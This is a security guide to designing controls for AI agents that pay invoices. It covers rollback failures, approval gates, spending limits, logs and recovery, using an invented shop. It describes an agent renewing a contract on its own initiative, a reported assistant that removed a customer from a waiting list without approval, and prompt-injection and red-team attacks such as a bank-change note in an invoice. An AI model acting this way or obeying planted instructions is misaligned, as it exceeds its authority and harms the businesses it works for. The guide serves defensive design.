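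Suppose a software team must keep two kinds of release available. A normal release needs approval and then deployment, while an emergency release deploys first and files a report afterwards. The policy forbids approval after deployment. Each plan is safe on its own, but the checker rejects the combination:

1. It removes the emergency sequence, because after deployment the normal release could finish only in the forbidden order.
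2. It then removes the normal sequence, because the emergency release no longer has any way to finish.

Computer-checked proofs cover the core of the checker. In tests with 2 to 128 possible results, accepting a change took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds. Steps that can run in any order take more computation to check, because six of them have 720 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800.

The guarantee assumes that every tool call passes through the trusted software and that the agent cannot alter the record. If the agent pays a supplier by another route, the checker may approve an unsafe restore because the record omits the payment, just as a valid hash chain can omit an action. The software must also register the relevant calls in advance, which is easier for a purchasing process than for an open-ended coding task.

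### Five ways a restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues tested for a wider range of failures than repeated payments and found five kinds. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five frameworks, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run and looked for problems that could affect the task's outcome.

| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a file, but the restored workspace has an unchecked version | 67% |
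| Restored parts come from different moments | The conversation includes a passed test, but the files predate the fix | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | An old recipient list still includes a former employee | 11% |
| The agent's next attempt turns out differently | A random selection of tests misses a bug that the first selection found | 68% |
| The agent forgets an outside effect | It creates a second cloud credential and leaves the first one active | 2% |

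The last figure is low mainly because few of the tasks involved lasting changes to outside services, so it is weak evidence about payment agents. The two highest figures include ordinary reliability problems as well as security holes, but the researchers built attacks from a sample of 30 failures, and all 30 worked.

Saving more state solves only part of the problem. The E2B framework saves a sandbox's files together with the memory of its running programs. It did not have the first two failures in the table, but it still had the other three.

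Restoring an agent may not remove the original mistake either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs. According to this analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it.

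### What operators should not roll back

Approvals, secrets and logs should stay outside the state that a checkpoint restores.

The service that issues an approval should record its use and refuse any attempt to reuse it, regardless of what is in the agent's memory. LangGraph pauses for a new answer when someone replays an approval step, but asking a person again is a weaker safeguard because a reviewer who doesn't know about the first $500 transfer may approve another.

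Restoring a checkpoint that contains a key brings back the key the agent held at the time, even if the operator has since replaced it. Old copies can also last a long time. E2B, for example, keeps snapshots until someone deletes them. With a credential proxy, the sandbox has no key to save. The vault's own records must not be rolled back either. *ACRFence* cites a reported problem in HashiCorp Vault in which a single-use token reappeared after a snapshot restore.

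A rollback should add an entry to the log and leave the earlier ones in place, as ADK does. The harness should check the record of outside effects before the agent acts again. A restore also shouldn't reset spending totals, because an agent with a limit of $200 in ten minutes could then spend another $200.

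## A payment agent designed with all five controls

Keys and saved records can stop an agent from making the same payment twice, but they can't show whether the company wanted to make the payment at all. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, illustrates the problem by giving the same invoice work to an employee, an ordinary program and an agent. While they work, a document-signing subscription comes up for renewal.

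| | Employee | Ordinary software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved invoice | Reviews and submits it | Checks it against fixed rules and processes it | Interprets the request and uses approved tools |
| Unexpected renewal | Recognises a new commitment and asks | Stops, because no rule covers it | May decide that renewing helps the task, and try to pay |

The renewal could pass every payment check, since the vendor and the amount may both be permitted. But it commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and putting the approval boundary outside the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies, similarly recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

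The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also pointed to a real case of this kind, which ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI suggests describing a deployment in three terms before choosing its controls.

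- **Reachable surface:** everything the agent could read, change or set in motion, and everywhere it could send information.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm that remains possible once the controls are working.
- **Maximum completed effect:** the most serious outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

Suppose the shop from the refund example wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The shop and all its figures are invented. It has $240,000 in its main bank account and pays about eight small invoices a day, worth $12,000 in total. Dana manages the accounts.

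The quickest setup would give the agent the key to the main account and access to the supplier records, the contracts and the company's email. At worst, the company would then lose the whole balance. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with access this broad. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

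### The design

Dana's version puts a payment gateway between the agent and the bank. The gateway, a small program outside the sandbox, is the enforcement point.

| Control | Setting |
|---|---|
| Role | The agent can read invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, and request payments to known suppliers. It can't add suppliers, change bank details or accept contracts. |
| Limits | $5,000 per payment and $20,000 in any 24 hours. Dana pays larger invoices herself. |
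| Secret | A credential proxy adds the bank key. The key works only for a separate account, which the shop tops up to $20,000 each morning. |
| Approval gate | Dana must approve any payment that doesn't match a purchase order or contract already approved by a person. |
| Log | The gateway records each payment in a hash chain that the agent can't write to. Every evening a program compares the log with the bank's list of payments. |
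| Recovery | Dana has a written plan for mistaken payments and practises it. |

The approval rule doesn't rely on the agent to say whether a payment is a new commitment. The gateway looks for an approved order or contract and holds the payment if it finds none. Surapani and colleagues' pre-deployment checklist includes checking whether any authorization depends on the model describing its own intent truthfully. Payment approval would depend on that if the gateway relied on a label such as "routine invoice".

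The gateway also refuses a payment if any limit is missing from its policy. The Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits to bound the damage. Yet *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found that one of the agents it examined, which asks a user to confirm each purchase, created its payment authorizations without any limits.

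### The largest daily loss

| Arrangement | Calculation | Largest loss in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the main account, no limits | Whole balance | $240,000 |
| Limit of $5,000 per payment only | 48 × $5,000 | $240,000 |
| Both limits | 4 × $5,000 | $20,000 |

The per-payment limit doesn't reduce the worst-case loss, because the agent can make 48 payments. The daily limit cuts it to a twelfth. If the gateway fails and releases everything, the separate account still caps the loss at its balance of $20,000, or at $40,000 if the payments fall on both sides of the morning top-up.

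These figures assume that somebody notices the wrong payments within a day. If nobody noticed for five working days, the loss could reach $100,000, which is why the design includes the evening comparison with the bank's list. The figures also count only the money sent, as does the bound in *ActWithin* (2026), a system for limiting wrong payments by agents. They leave out the harm from disclosing suppliers' prices or bank details. To limit that harm, the sandbox can connect only to the model provider, the accounting system and the gateway, and the gateway writes the note sent with each payment.

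### A valid invoice

Harlow Packaging sends an invoice for $1,840. It matches a purchase order that a manager approved, and the goods have arrived.

| Step | What decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A daily job starts the agent with a token for paying that day's invoices | The sign-on service, which checks that Dana authorised the job | Somebody else could instruct the agent, but only within its role and limits |
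| The agent reads the invoice and requests a payment | The model, which picks the supplier, invoice and amount | The gateway holds a request that doesn't match the order |
| The gateway checks the supplier, the order and past payments | The gateway's rules | A faulty rule could release up to $20,000. If the gateway is down, invoices wait |
| The gateway reserves $1,840 of the daily allowance | The gateway's database | Simultaneous payments could exceed the limit, but not the account's balance |
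| The proxy adds the bank key | The credential proxy | Without the key, the bank refuses. A thief with the key could empty the separate account |
| The bank sends the money | The bank | If no reply arrives, the gateway keeps the reservation and asks the bank before retrying |
| The gateway records the result | The log service | The gateway makes no more payments until it can write to the log |

Dana does nothing at this step. If she had to approve every matching invoice, she would get about 2,000 requests a year and might soon stop reading them.

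### A renewal that needs approval

The document-signing company sends a notice that another year will cost $1,200. The company is a known supplier, and the amount is well under the limit.

1. The model decides that the renewal is part of its job and requests the payment. The design assumes it will sometimes make this mistake.
2. The gateway finds no approved contract for the coming year and holds the payment. This check depends on good records. If someone entered the old contract without an end date, the gateway would match the renewal to it and pay.
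3. The approval service sends Dana a card with the supplier, the amount, the new term and the reason for the hold. If the service is down or she doesn't answer within two days, the request expires and the subscription may lapse.
4. Dana decides. If she approves without reading, the shop loses $1,200 and has a contract it may not want.
5. After an approval, the gateway runs the stored request once, and only if it is unchanged, as in Agent Step-Up.

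Dana accepts the contract terms herself because the agent's permission to pay doesn't allow it to sign contracts. Her approval doesn't change the agent's limits. Approvals work the same way in an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), where an agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000 prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. The payment goes to a person with the authority to approve it, and the same two limits apply to the agent's next proposal.

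The agent might also try to renew by clicking a button on the vendor's website, which could charge a card already on file. The gateway's rules wouldn't prevent this because no request would reach the gateway, so the sandbox's network limit has to block the site.

After Dana's approval, the log contains this entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | Dana, identified through single sign-on |
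| Agent and task | Payables agent, version 1.3, paying invoices due today |
| Sources read | Renewal notice 88, supplier record 31 |
| Request | Pay supplier 31 for notice 88, $1,200 |
| Policy decision | Held under policy version 6: no approved order or contract |
| Approval | Dana, 10:42:51, signature covering this exact request |
| Request that ran | Pay supplier 31 for notice 88, $1,200 |
| Destination | Account on file for supplier 31, ending 2206 |
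| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference P-5107 |
| Daily allowance used | $11,240 of $20,000 |
| Time | 10:43:07 |
| Previous entry's hash | 7c1e…94b0 |

OpenAI's minimum list for such records covers the same information, from who started the task to what effect the action had. OpenAI also advises redacting sensitive content, so the entry refers to the notice by number instead of copying it.

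### An invoice with injected instructions

Harlow's next invoice, for $2,300, matches an approved order. But an attacker has broken into Harlow's email and added a note saying that the company has changed banks, finance has approved the new account, and payment is urgent.

*GreyZone* (2026) tests nearly the same attack on a simulated banking assistant. In one run, the assistant chose a payee and a payment method, then asked the user to confirm, as its system prompt required. This protection is weak because a planted note could contain an instruction to skip the confirmation.

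In Dana's design, the note may mislead the model, but the payment tool has no field for an account number. It accepts only a supplier, an invoice and an amount, and the gateway looks up the account on file. If the model tries to edit the supplier record instead, the accounting system rejects the change because the agent's role doesn't allow it. Harlow receives its $2,300 in the usual account. If the accounting system wrongly allowed the edit, the money would go to the attacker, up to the daily limit.

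The model could still pass the attacker's request on to Dana. She should then phone Harlow on a number the shop already has, not the one on the invoice. If she skips the call and updates the record, payments to the attacker will pass every later check. A second employee must therefore confirm any change to bank details, and the first payment to a new account needs approval.

As with Progent, none of these checks involves recognising the note as an attack. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about a calendar assistant that reads a planted request for salary data.

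### Recovering a mistaken payment

OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate jobs, and that responders need to do both. Dana therefore plans to pause the gateway first, then revoke the agent's token, and then ask the bank which payments it can still cancel.

Undoing a payment that has already gone out requires a compensating action. If the shop pays through ACH, the US network for transfers between bank accounts, it can reverse a payment only for certain errors. Nacha, which governs the network, lists these errors in *Reversals and Enforcement* and requires the reversal to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the payment settles. If a payment settles on a Monday, the reversal must arrive by the following Monday, assuming there are no holidays.

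| Mistake | Grounds for an ACH reversal? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice twice | Yes | Credit on the supplier's next invoice |
| Paying the wrong supplier | Yes | Ask the supplier to return the money |
| Paying $2,300 instead of $230 | Yes, with a corrected payment | Credit on the next invoice |
| Renewing an unwanted subscription | No | Cancel under the contract's terms |

Even a permitted reversal may fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank has no obligation to process it and may return it if the account lacks the money. The money will probably still be there if an honest supplier received it, but not if a thief did. The unwanted renewal isn't an error under these rules, because the right company received the right amount. For new commitments, the approval gate therefore matters far more than the recovery plan.

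### NVIDIA's four recurring failures

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, spent six months testing agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that the exploitable agents usually shared the same failures. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The testers often succeeded by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging, and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave them control of its machine. Blocking outbound connections slowed the team, but some agents still revealed their secrets in the chat.

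| Failure | Dana's design | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who can use the agent | Only Dana's authorised job can start it | Suppliers can still influence it through invoices |
| Tools that run arbitrary code | The agent has no command line and can't install software | A malicious PDF could exploit a flaw in the program that reads invoices |
| Open outbound network | Three permitted destinations | Data could leak through one of them |
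| Secrets in plain text | The bank key stays outside the sandbox | The agent can still request permitted payments |

On paper, the design covers all four failures. NVIDIA calls missing access control the most common, but it doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each failure appeared. Its findings are therefore a good checklist but can't show how widespread each problem is. The red team was also looking for what an attacker could do, and an agent that is only trying to help could avoid all four failures and still renew the subscription.

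### What to add first, and what it costs

Surapani and colleagues consider identity and runtime enforcement essential even for a company with one agent, fixed tools and no sub-agents. They also call audit records important, but say that detailed delegation rules can wait. For a shop with little engineering time, a sensible order would be:

1. Open the separate account, remove tools the agent doesn't need and restrict who can use it. Let the agent prepare payments, but have Dana release each one in the bank's own website.
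2. Give the agent its own identity, limit its network access and move the accounting system's credentials behind the proxy.
3. Build the gateway, with both limits and the matching rule, and test it with planted instructions and duplicate invoices.
4. Put the bank key in the proxy and let matching invoices through automatically, starting with a lower daily limit.
5. Add the hash chain. Until then, an ordinary log and the bank's own records will expose most discrepancies.

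Dana should write the recovery plan before step 4, when payments start to go out without her. This order follows the six agencies' advice to increase access and autonomy in phases. But the agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a cautious reader could conclude that the shop should stop after step 3.

| Control | Delay | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Role and limits | Usually well under a second | Supplier records, contract dates and limits |
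| Credential proxy | Under a millisecond in CapSeal's tests | Replacing keys and updating permitted sites |
| Approval gate | Minutes to days | Dana's time, and a deputy when she is away |
| Log | Under a millisecond, if anchoring runs in the background | Storage, deletion of old data and the evening comparison |
| Recovery plan | None until something goes wrong | Practice runs and current bank contacts |

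Surapani and colleagues estimate that a detailed policy check may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 86.9 milliseconds with payment controls and 8.0 without them. Supplier invoices can wait that long. A bigger concern is that the controls may refuse legitimate requests. In the same experiment, only 52.8% of these succeeded under the spending policy.

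People's time is probably the largest running cost. If one in 20 of the shop's 2,000 payments needs approval and each takes five minutes, Dana spends a little over eight hours a year on them. Keeping the order and contract records accurate will take longer, and poor records lead to more approval requests. Outside rules also change, and Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, for example, describes new fraud-monitoring rules that took practical effect on June 22, 2026.

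### Where OpenAI and NVIDIA differ

OpenAI's checklist starts from the business side, with an inventory of agents, their owners and what each can affect. It also calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds. NVIDIA's red team ranks technical barriers, putting control over who can use the agent first, followed by the sandbox and the network. Its July list doesn't include approvals, logs or recovery. Both companies sell or promote products for running agents, and OpenAI's guide contains advice, not test results.

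The gap narrowed in August, when NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* added human approval for high-impact production changes, rollback plans and records that the agent can't alter. Disagreement remains over using language models as reviewers. OpenAI describes "guardian agents" that can evaluate and authorise access, but says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. NVIDIA would let risk signals tighten an agent's permissions but never extend them.

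NVIDIA's rule suits the shop better. A model could flag an unusual invoice for Dana even when it matches an order, and a false alarm would take her a few minutes to check. If the model could also release payments the gateway had held, one invoice that fooled it could cost the shop up to $5,000.
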